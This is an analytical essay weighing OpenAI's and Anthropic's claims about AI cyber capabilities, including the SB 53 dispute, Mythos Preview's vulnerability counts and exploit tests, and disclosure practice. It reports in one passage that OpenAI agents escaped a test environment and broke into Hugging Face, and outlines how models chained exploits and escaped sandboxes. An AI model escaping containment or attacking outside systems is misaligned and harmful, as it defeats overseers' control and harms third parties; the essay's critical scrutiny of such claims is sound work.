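Precaution makes sense when missing a danger would do far more harm than adding an unnecessary safeguard. But people tend to drop the qualification when they repeat the label. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex says that the company lacked definitive evidence. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the same model as the first to hit the High category.

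### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High

GPT-5.3-Codex is a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. To decide its cyber level, OpenAI looked at past attacks that did severe harm and concluded that each needed three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and performing consistently. It chose one benchmark for each skill and set a "canary" threshold on each benchmark. OpenAI regards passing all three thresholds as necessary but not sufficient for the High level. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all.

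The new model's gains over GPT-5.2-Codex were uneven. The two were level on professional capture-the-flag challenges. On CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, the score rose from 87% to 90%. On OpenAI's cyber range, the new model completed 12 of 15 scenarios, against 8 for the old one. A scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. In one scenario, the new model worked out for itself how to exploit a modified server program. Earlier models had managed that only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed.

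Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found less improvement. In its tests of vulnerability research and exploitation, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 80% for another GPT-5.2 model. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the harder challenges, which involved multi-stage attacks. Irregular ran the older models with different software around them, so the small drops are weak evidence that the model got worse, but the results don't show a large improvement in exploit development. OpenAI's hesitation was reasonable on this evidence.

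### The dispute over California's SB 53

SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and forbids misleading statements about whether they have followed it. Within days of the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law. It argued that a High cyber rating triggered special safeguards against misalignment (the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging research), and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

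OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and pointed to a note in the system card. According to the note, the company had meant to require the extra safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that its internal experts agreed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

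The disputed text is a table in the *Preparedness Framework* that lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the risk column, where OpenAI describes a model that could get around the company's own sandboxes and monitoring. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. OpenAI's reading is possible because the misalignment safeguards seem to address the specific risk of a model evading those controls. The critics' reading is more natural because the requirement does not list autonomy as a condition, and OpenAI concedes that the wording could give that impression.

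Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its handling of the evidence is hard to defend. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to take enough steps to realise a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, without a human directing it. Automating attacks from start to finish is one of the two ways a model can reach High, and OpenAI had just said that it could not rule this out for this model. The definitions differ in places (autonomy includes deceiving people where an attack requires it) but overlap heavily.

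OpenAI also acknowledges in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. According to the card, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI thus treated uncertainty about autonomy as a reason to do without safeguards, even though it treated uncertainty about hacking as a reason for them.

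OpenAI was monitoring internal use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment. If the requirement applied, the monitoring alone could not have met it. Whether OpenAI broke the law is a separate question that would depend partly on how a court reads the company's own ambiguous promise.

### What has happened since February

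The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Penalties under SB 53 could run into millions of dollars.

On 28 May, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. The newer document states the precautionary rule that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. But its table of cyber tiers has no column of required safeguards like the one that caused the dispute, and a separate passage promises only "appropriate" measures. That may prevent another argument over where a phrase is placed, but it also gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

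In February, OpenAI promised to make its meaning explicit in a future *Preparedness Framework*. It said again on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the document. It was still using the April 2025 definitions when it rated Astra in September.

In July, OpenAI agents working on a cyber evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Safeguards for internal deployment are meant to prevent this kind of harm, but the agents ran on models later than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the incident can't be used to judge that model's classification. In a letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published on 4 August, several states accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that the test environment was actually isolated.

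The incident also reopened the argument about labels. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), Calvin and the Midas Project's founder said the agents seemed to meet the Critical definition. OpenAI maintained that it had rated its models before Astra, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. A successful attack on a real company is better evidence of ability than a benchmark score. But it proves Critical capability only if Hugging Face was a "hardened" target and the method was "novel", and the framework's threshold gives no test for either term.

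The break-in fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In late August, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The legislative session was in its final days, and it was unclear whether the change could pass in time. Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers.

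## Do Anthropic's published figures support its claims about Mythos?

Anthropic had no "High" or "Critical" label for Mythos Preview, so its case in April 2026 depended on its figures. The most important were thousands of severe vulnerabilities, 181 successful exploits in a Firefox test, and a run costing under $50 that found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

Six days after the launch, the security writer Davi Ottenheimer published the fullest attack on these figures, *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, on flyingpenguin. He went through the system card's seven pages on cybersecurity and found "ALL marketing and basically no evidence". *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*, from Tom's Hardware, gives a milder verdict of "part-marketing, part-truth".

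### "Thousands" of severe vulnerabilities

Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities beyond the few they could describe. Mythos Preview had rated the severity itself, so Anthropic paid security contractors to review reports by hand. By April they had reviewed 198. Their rating matched the model's in 89% of cases and was within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if contractors confirmed the remaining findings at the same rate, the model would have found more than a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones. They acknowledged that they could not be certain of the ratings.

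Tom's Hardware objected that "thousands" was an extrapolation from 198 reviews. The sample size is the lesser problem. If Anthropic had drawn the 198 reports at random, the 95% confidence interval around the 89% share (176 or 177 reports) would run from about 84% to 93%, whether the remaining pile contained 5,000 findings or 50,000.

But Anthropic sent contractors the bugs it considered most severe rather than a random sample, which could bias the result in either direction. Choosing the bugs with the highest ratings also selects for the model's overestimates, which would lower agreement, but the worst bugs may also be the easiest to recognise, which would raise it. Carlini and colleagues don't say whether the contractors saw the model's rating before giving their own. If they did, some of the agreement may have come from contractors deferring to the model.

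Agreement on severity means that an expert and the model gave similar estimates of how much damage a flaw could do. It doesn't show how many reports were false alarms, whether an older tool would have found the same flaws, or whether anyone could build a working exploit for them. Tom's Hardware raised the last point, noting that the model had failed to exploit the Linux flaws it found and that Anthropic itself doubted the FFmpeg flaw was exploitable.

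The article left out the local Linux attacks that did succeed. It also wrongly described one test as covering 7,000 "software stacks", when Anthropic had tried each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects. In that test, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest of five tiers and took control of the running program in ten fully patched targets, which is the top tier. Opus 4.6 reached the third tier only once and never went higher. Ten is far fewer than thousands, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, but the ten hijacks are direct evidence about exploitation, unlike the severity reviews.

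Ottenheimer objected that the system card gives no count of the vulnerabilities and that the claim of thousands appears only in the technical post and the launch announcement. Anthropic's documents therefore cite one another, he argued, without any outside check. He also found no false-positive rate, no comparison with fuzzers (tools that feed a program random input to make it crash), and no partner willing to confirm a specific finding.

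Most of this criticism was fair in April. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, searched the public CVE records that month and found 40 credited to Anthropic's researchers. Carlini and colleagues compared Mythos with older Claude models but reported no comparison with a fuzzer given the same budget. Ottenheimer was wrong, however, to infer that Anthropic's researchers had refused to put their names to the number, since Carlini and more than twenty colleagues signed the post that contains it.

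### What later reviews confirmed

Anthropic gave much better figures on 22 May. Mythos Preview had by then scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of its findings high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these. Anthropic reported that 1,587 (90.6%) were real vulnerabilities and that 1,094 (62.4%) were confirmed as high or critical. Applying the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings gives the company's projection of nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities.

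The April figure of 89% exact agreement now looks too optimistic. Reviewers confirmed 1,094 of these 1,752 findings as high, or 62.4%. Exact agreement cannot have exceeded that share, because a reviewer who agrees exactly with a "high" rating has also confirmed the flaw as high. The claim of "thousands" is still plausible, since only about a fifth of the 4,450 unchecked findings would have to be confirmed for the total to reach 2,000.

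In flyingpenguin's *Mythos Grading Mythos*, Ottenheimer answered that the 90.6% describes only the findings that people checked, not all 23,019 that the model reported across all severities. That is correct, and the unchecked findings may well be weaker. But Anthropic had projected from the 6,202 alone, and the margin is wide. In *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing*, published on 8 June, Ottenheimer (2026) still told company boards that the capability claim was "unverified and increasingly contradicted". That was too strong a statement about finding flaws, given the May figures.

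Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public dashboard of its work on open-source software, covering all Claude models. By 2 November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 as real. For 1,868 findings, the dashboard compares the model's severity rating with the firm's:

| Model's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
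| Critical (302) | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 56% |
| High (1,128) | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 96% |
| Medium (404) | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 91% |
| Low (34) | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 79% |

The firms agreed with 88% of the severity ratings overall, almost the same as in April, but most of that agreement comes from the large "high" group. They upheld only 170 of the 302 "critical" ratings. At that rate, they would confirm about 560 of every thousand flaws rated critical. The April projection of more than a thousand critical flaws therefore remains unproven. In the table, the firms themselves rated a total of 189 flaws critical.

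Even these percentages probably make the model look better than it is. The table covers only findings that Anthropic has reported to a project or plans to report, so those that the firms rejected or marked down are less likely to appear. Of the findings in the table that the model rated high or critical, 96% stayed in those two levels, compared with 62% in the May count, which included rejected reports.

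Maintainers, who look after each open-source project, are stricter still. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the severity ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic replies that maintainers often apply their own rules that the model has no access to. That explains some of the gap, but those rules also reflect how people use the software, which affects how much harm a flaw can do.

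Garrity, who works at VulnCheck, also doubted the reported share of real flaws because Anthropic's ledger of findings contained 245 withdrawn entries and only 202 fixed ones. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) partly answers this doubt by explaining that an entry can count as withdrawn merely because somebody edited it and gave it a new fingerprint, so 245 is only an upper limit on the number of findings retracted as false alarms. But the same page defines "true positive" broadly, including flaws that others had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Garrity also found that the ledger listed 202 fixes while the dashboard at the time showed 421, a mismatch the page doesn't explain.

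Patches are stronger evidence, because a maintainer with no stake in Anthropic has to decide a flaw is worth fixing. The May totals below come from Anthropic's update and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list post that quoted the dashboard the day after Anthropic announced it.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
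| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

In April, Carlini and colleagues said that contractors validated every report before it was sent. By May, most reports were being sent without that step, which Anthropic disclosed and attributed to requests from maintainers. In November, Anthropic also lowered its total number of reports after finding that many duplicated its other reports.

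The small number of patches made some experts suspicious. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the data "fishy" and objected to having to take Anthropic's word for it. Anthropic said in May that the number was low because maintainers were still early in their 90-day window, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and many had more reports than they could handle. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

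The first reason no longer applies to the early reports. Even if all 629 known patches had gone to the 1,596 reports sent by May, about 60% of those would still have been unpatched more than five months later, leaving aside any that Anthropic has since removed as duplicates. But maintainers are overloaded, and an unpatched flaw may still be real. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports in total by November.

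The later figures show that Claude models have found thousands of real vulnerabilities. Users of Mythos Preview have also begun to publish their own results. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* credits an early version with finding 271 of the flaws fixed in Firefox 150. The later figures don't show how many flaws are critical, and the November totals don't show how many Mythos Preview found, because they pool all the models. None of these counts shows how many of the flaws Mythos Preview could exploit.

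### The 181 Firefox exploits

The Firefox test does measure exploitation, but many readers misunderstood its 181 successes. They were successful attempts by Mythos Preview to exploit flaws that the older Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla had already fixed in the next version of Firefox. Nearly all of them used the same two flaws. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) wrongly described them as 181 usable attacks made from flaws that Mythos Preview had found itself.

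According to the system card, Anthropic sorted the crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 into 50 categories and gave the model being tested the whole collection. It ran five trials per category, 250 in all. In each trial, it told the model to start with a particular category but let it move on to any other. To succeed, the model had to write an exploit that copied a secret into another directory, which JavaScript cannot do on its own. An attempt received full marks for running the attacker's code and half marks for partial control.

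Mythos Preview earned full marks in 181 of 250 trials (72.4%) and half marks in another 29. According to *Firefox 147*, an online summary of the test, Opus 4.6 earned full marks in two of 250 trials (0.8%) and turned a crash into at least partial control in 15.2%.

Anthropic then repeated the test without the crashes from the two bugs used most often. Mythos Preview's rate of full success fell to 4.4%, by Ottenheimer's reading of a chart in the system card. In his view, the 72.4% measured how often a model could rediscover "the obvious answer". Anthropic suggested that the weaker Sonnet 4.6 could identify the same two bugs but failed to exploit them. Ottenheimer argued from this that the new model's only remaining advantage was "mechanical follow-through" in writing the exploit, a task for which human hackers have had software libraries for a decade.

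Ottenheimer is right about the statistics. If almost every successful attempt uses the same two bugs, 250 trials show that the model is reliable with those bugs, but they are little evidence of how it would do with others. A fairer measure of range is the number of different bugs the model exploited. According to the system card, Mythos Preview exploited four, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and did so unreliably. That is an improvement, but a much smaller one than 181 against two.

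But his conclusion doesn't follow. The skill he dismissed as mechanical is the one that worried Anthropic most. If Sonnet 4.6 could recognise the best bugs but not exploit them, while Mythos Preview could do both, the test isolated that skill rather well. Anthropic based its account of Sonnet on only a few transcripts, so neither side should rely on it heavily.

The 4.4% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the remaining crashes anyone could exploit. Many crashes are harmless, and if only two or three of the others were exploitable, even an expert would have scored low. Anthropic says Mythos Preview still beat the older models in this version, although its lead in full successes was at most 4.4 percentage points. An attacker only needs to pick one bug that works, and Mythos Preview did so in most trials. Ottenheimer thinks a competent human would have settled on the same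 two bugs faster, but neither he nor Anthropic reports testing one.

Anthropic's later evidence addresses the objection better than anything it published in April. In May, Cheng and colleagues reported results on ExploitBench, which assigns the model one flaw at a time so that it cannot keep exploiting the same one. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

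### Which browser protections were missing?

Anthropic ran the Firefox test on the browser's JavaScript engine rather than the complete browser, using a harness that imitated the part of Firefox that handles web pages. The harness left out the process sandbox, which keeps code that has taken over a page from reaching the rest of the computer, and "other defense-in-depth mitigations" that the system card doesn't list. An attacker trying to take over a computer through Firefox would have needed at least one more exploit to get out of the sandbox.

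Anthropic disclosed the missing sandbox in the main text of the system card, but the technical post, where the number 181 appears, mentions it only in a footnote. Later in the post, Carlini and colleagues write that all the exploits it discusses ran "on the fully hardened system, with all defenses enabled". They probably meant the attacks on newly found flaws, which they discuss in that part of the post, but as written the sentence is false for the Firefox test. The critics who complained about the missing sandbox had learned of it from Anthropic, but they were right that the headline number gave the wrong impression.

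The post makes stronger claims about complete browsers. In one case, Carlini and colleagues say, the model chained four vulnerabilities to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. In another, a web page let its author write to the kernel of a visitor's operating system, though the researchers worked with the model to extend an exploit it had begun alone. Either result would matter more than all 181 successes in the stripped-down test. But Anthropic withheld the details because the flaws were still unpatched, so outsiders had to judge its browser work by the stripped-down test.

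### What did the OpenBSD flaw cost to find?

Carlini and colleagues report that their OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but they warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody can know beforehand which run will succeed.

The $50 figure covers only the run that found the flaw and leaves out the cost of the runs that didn't. An average run cost at most $20, so $50 would pay for two or three. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw, three runs would find it about 0.3% of the time, and the expected cost of finding it would be at most $20,000.

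Even that estimate is uncertain, because it depends on a single success. If the runs were independent and equally likely to succeed, one success in a thousand would be compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 180 to 1 in 40,000, and so with an expected cost from $3,600 to $800,000. But the runs were not really alike, since each started from a different file. Anthropic doesn't report a second search of the same files, which might find the flaw more easily or miss it altogether.

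The full $20,000 also shouldn't be treated as the cost of finding one flaw, because the search produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40, the average cost was about $500. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many were serious, only that the 27-year-old flaw was the most critical. These figures appear to cover only the use of the model, not the wages of the people who set up the search, checked the results and reported them.

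The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not take it over, so the cost of finding it is weak evidence of what exploits cost to build. In a more useful test, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel, and the model chose 40 that looked exploitable. It then tried to write an attack for each that would give an ordinary user administrator access, and more than half of the attempts succeeded.

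Carlini and colleagues describe two of these attacks in detail. One used a first flaw to read the kernel's memory and a second to make the kernel grant the attacker administrator rights. Building it took under a day and cost under $2,000. Leaving out failed attempts understates this cost much less than it does the OpenBSD one, because most attempts worked. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, including them would at most double the figure, to $4,000.

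That is still not an average, because Anthropic picked the two attacks it thought showed the model's abilities best. Both need a network permission that most hardened machines disable. Carlini and colleagues say such work has historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks per bug, but they give no measured time or cost for a person working on the same flaws.

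## What can outsiders check when methods are withheld as dangerous?

A working browser exploit, like those Anthropic withheld in April, is an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if published. Critics such as Bruce Schneier accept that some details have to stay secret, but they dispute how much must be withheld and how far anyone should believe a claim while its details are secret.

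### Why developers keep flaws secret

Someone who obtains a working exploit can use it at once, without understanding it. If Anthropic had published its FreeBSD attack before the fix, anybody able to run a script could have taken over the affected servers. A description of the flaw alone is less dangerous, but it still saves an attacker the work of finding the flaw.

Security researchers have long dealt with this problem through coordinated disclosure. They typically give the software maker 90 days before going public, which gives it time to fix the flaw and a reason to hurry. According to Tech Brew, Google and Microsoft quarreled in 2015 after Google disclosed a flaw under a rigid 90-day policy. Anthropic adopted the same 90-day window. Once a fix is out, its policy has been to wait another 45 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the update.

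Waiting to publish after a fix now protects users less. Carlini and colleagues point out that a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. They say Mythos Preview built its Linux attacks from only a CVE identifier and a reference to the fix. An attacker with a similar model could do the same while Anthropic was still waiting to publish.

Anthropic now accepts part of this argument. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), it announced that it would shorten the 90-day window to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others, starting with flaws it reports in January 2027. The wait after a fix will fall to 30 days. The company said it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months, because different models increasingly find the same flaws. Long secrecy is harder to justify if attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway.

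### How much should an uninspected claim count?

In their April essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and David Lie called Anthropic's examples a "highlight reel" and asked how often the model raised false alarms. They noted that similar models had caught nearly every real bug but had also reported plausible bugs in correct code. flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) advised readers to wait until 6 July, when Anthropic's promised public report was due, before making any strategy, purchase or risk decision that depended on the Mythos claim.

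Hidden evidence deserves less weight than open evidence. Anthropic gains when people believe its model is powerful, and outsiders cannot catch its mistakes until it publishes the details. Such evidence still deserves some weight, because roughly 50 organisations had the model and could test it themselves, and Anthropic had promised to publish its reports later, so it risked embarrassment if the claims were false.

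At first, those organisations could say little in public because they had signed confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic loosened in May. A spokeswoman said the partners had originally asked for the agreements, according to Tech Brew. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for more sharing. The agreements may explain why, in April, Ottenheimer found no partner willing to confirm a specific finding, so the partners' silence was poor evidence against the claims.

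Secrecy also skews the public examples. Carlini and colleagues say the zero-day exploits they could discuss were the simplest, which would make the model look weaker than it is. But they chose the two Linux attacks they describe in detail to show the model at its best, so readers cannot tell whether the public examples understate or overstate its ability overall.

How much proof to demand depends on the decision. A company can reasonably wait for better evidence before paying for Mythos. But a hospital should not wait for that evidence before it starts installing updates faster, because faster updates are useful even if Anthropic exaggerated, and a delay could leave the hospital open to attack.

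### What could developers publish safely?

| Material | Value to an attacker | Reasonable treatment | Did Anthropic publish it in April? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit code for an unpatched flaw | Immediate attacks | Keep secret until users have had time to install a fix | No, but it gave hashes for some |
| Details of an unpatched flaw | A head start on an exploit | Keep secret until a fix or a deadline | No, but it gave hashes for some |
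| Prompts and scaffolds | Small if simple, large if elaborate | Publish simple ones and show elaborate ones to reviewers | Yes, in outline |
| Test design | Small | Publish, but hold back some answers | In part |
| Sample sizes | None | Publish | For some searches |
| Failure rates | Very small | Publish | For some tests, with no overall false-alarm rate |
| Budgets | Small | Publish | For some searches |
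| Human help | Small | Publish | In general terms |

Scaffolds are the hardest to judge. Anthropic's was simple enough that describing it gave little away, but a good one can be valuable to an attacker. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the hackers' hardest task in a 2025 espionage campaign was building the software that directed Claude.

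Developers have a different reason to hide parts of a test. A later model may learn published answers in training and score well without being any better at hacking. Developers can avoid this by describing the method but withholding the answers. Government findings may give outsiders even less to examine than developers' reports do. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a US executive order provides for a classified benchmark to assess frontier models.

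The argument that details are too dangerous to publish is weakest for numbers. Carlini and colleagues report that their FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000, which gives an attacker almost no information about the flaws. They mention nearly a dozen successful chains of flaws in the Linux kernel but not how many attempts the model made, which they could also have disclosed. For the browser attacks that researchers helped to extend, they could have listed the human steps and the hours spent without naming the browser.

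For memory flaws, Anthropic had a tool that checks whether the program really misused memory, and by April it had seen no false alarms in FFmpeg. It had no such automatic check for logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, so Schneier and Lie's question matters most for those. Six weeks later, Anthropic published an overall rate of confirmed findings without exposing any unpatched flaw, so danger does not explain why it gave no overall rate in April. The small number of reviews finished by then might explain it.

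Outsiders may be unable to check even figures that are safe to publish. In October, Anthropic announced that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The company had surveyed a limited number of partners, and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. To judge that estimate, outsiders would need to know how Anthropic chose the partners and how each one verified the vulnerabilities it reported, and disclosing this would not help an attacker.

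### What does a hash prove?

In April, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of some of the evidence it withheld. Carlini and colleagues listed 15, eight for proofs of concept and seven for written reports. The targets included browsers, operating systems, cryptography libraries and a phone's lock screen.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash, in this case 56 characters long. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to write another file with the same hash. Anthropic could therefore finish a report and publish only its hash. When it releases the report, anyone can compute the hash again, and if the two match, the report is exactly the one Anthropic had in April.

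A hash hides a report's contents only if they are hard to guess. If a report on the online shop consisted of the words "accepts negative quantities", an attacker could hash that phrase and check whether the result matched the published hash. A long technical report is safe from this kind of guessing.

A hash proves a date only if someone outside the company can show when it was published. That is easy for a hash in a widely read post but harder for one in the ledger on Anthropic's dashboard, which listed 7,349 hashes by November. In May, Anthropic wrote on the dashboard that a hash could prove a finding's commitment date. By November, it warned that the date shown comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. Anyone who wants independent proof of the date needs an old copy of the ledger.

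The hash doesn't show whether the text is true, and Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that the hidden files "could be empty". The labels can also mislead. One April hash is labeled as a proof of concept against a virtual machine monitor, the software that separates cloud customers, but the model never produced a working exploit for that flaw.

Once Anthropic releases a report, outsiders can test the flaw. The dashboard now lists a flaw in Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor, that closely fits the unnamed one from April. But the ledger hashes a document in its own standard format with a different version of the hash function, so outsiders cannot use its entry to confirm the April hash. They need Anthropic to release the original file.

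The ledger is better than the April list in some ways. Anthropic says each sealed document includes the steps for reproducing the flaw and the original severity ratings, so nobody can quietly change a rating later. Withdrawn entries stay visible, which makes mistakes harder to hide.

Anthropic's description of the sealed documents does not mention failed runs, costs or human help. Suppose a company's best specialist found a real, severe flaw by hand and the company credited its model. The company could hash the report, release it on time and pass every check, even though its claim about AI was false.

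### The espionage report of November 2025

Anthropic had faced a similar dispute five months before the Mythos launch. In *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it described an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group that it called GTG-1002. According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), the company reported that the group had used Claude Code against 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic credited the AI with 80% to 90% of the work, including finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

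The report gave no indicators of compromise, which are network addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that help defenders look for the same intruder in their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that defenders couldn't use the report and that existing tools already detected the techniques it described. BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no answer. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but objected that nobody could tell which tasks AI had sped up compared with ordinary tools, or how often people had to step in.

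Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had chosen not to release them publicly. He also told CyberScoop that a person reviewed Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude tested them for weaknesses. He estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. He linked the group to China partly through its infrastructure and targets, and partly because it kept office hours and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, but said he could not reveal all the evidence.

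Private sharing may have helped the defenders who received the indicators, but it did not let the public check the report. There was also less reason for secrecy than with an unpatched flaw. Anthropic had already banned the accounts and announced the campaign, so the attackers knew someone had caught them. Publishing every trace might still have exposed victims or detection methods, but that risk hardly justified withholding more than the sensitive ones.

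Publishing indicators would not have let outsiders check the 80% to 90% figure, because it depends on what Anthropic counted. If Claude ran 900 scans and a person made 100 decisions, Claude performed 90% of the actions, though the person may have done most of the difficult thinking. Anthropic could have defined what it counted as an action and published the number of actions and human approvals at each stage without giving attackers anything useful.

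Later evidence has weakened some of the sceptics' arguments. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* reports that independent researchers thought agents could not yet complete multi-step tasks without human input. By June 2026, RAND's researchers had watched Claude Code complete whole attack chains with hardly any help. That makes Anthropic's account more plausible, but it does not show what happened in September 2025.

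Jackson, Raman and colleagues repeated the disputed figure in the introduction to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 white paper from the University of California, Berkeley. The introduction attributes the figure to Anthropic but does not mention the dispute. The paper criticises many AI risk thresholds for being only weakly connected to evidence.

### Deadlines and redacted reports

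A company can promise to publish its evidence by a fixed date. In April, Anthropic promised to release each hashed document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. For a flaw reported on launch day, the deadline was 20 August. Such a promise is easy to make, but outsiders have to wait, and by then a newer model may have replaced the one they want to judge.

Anthropic has also missed deadlines. In June, Garrity reported in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline undisclosed and that 168 more would reach it within a month. The ledger omitted the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had described in April, though the dashboard now lists it. Garrity (2026) later reported that the ledger was not updated again until about the end of August. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws were still overdue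 and gave the maintainers of the affected software 30 more days.

The new deadlines will have exceptions. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension when a maintainer is making progress, and further changes in "extenuating circumstances". The deadlines also don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed. This could exclude many findings, because most of the reports sent by November had gone out without an outside firm's review. Anthropic's own staff may have checked some of those, however.

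Redacted reports can appear sooner. A developer could state the type of software and flaw, the defences that were switched on, the number of attempts and the steps people carried out, while leaving out the product's name and the faulty code. This would answer many questions about uplift, but readers would still have to trust the summary. Small details can also reveal which product it is. Anthropic's post said the April virtual machine monitor was in production use and written in a memory-safe language, and only a handful of products fit that description.

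### Access for researchers and auditors

Schneier and Lie proposed funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, not a release to everyone. They argued that Anthropic's model probably performs worst on software unlike its training data, such as medical devices and industrial controls, but that an attacker who knows such a field could make up for that weakness. Specialists in those fields could test this, but the roughly 50 organisations with access could not cover every field. One blog reader objected that wider access would increase the risk of abuse, especially once professors shared the model with their students.

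Anthropic's October access scheme partly addresses the problem. Researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities can apply for its Defense tier, which covers work such as malware analysis and incident response. According to Claims Journal, only organisations can apply for the tier that adds authorised penetration testing, the work closest to exploit development. A statistician who wanted to examine Anthropic's sampling would probably not qualify for either tier.

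Access to a model also doesn't give outsiders access to the company's records. A researcher could usefully repeat the OpenBSD search to see whether the model finds the flaw again, but a new run cannot show how many attempts Anthropic made in April or what its staff did to help.

An outside auditor could examine those records. Schneier and Lie called for internationally coordinated rules for independent audits, along with compulsory publication of overall performance figures. To check exploit claims, an auditor would need the logs, the failed runs, a random sample of findings, and the right to publish conclusions without the company's approval. The company should be able to withhold only details that would help an attacker, and only for a fixed time.

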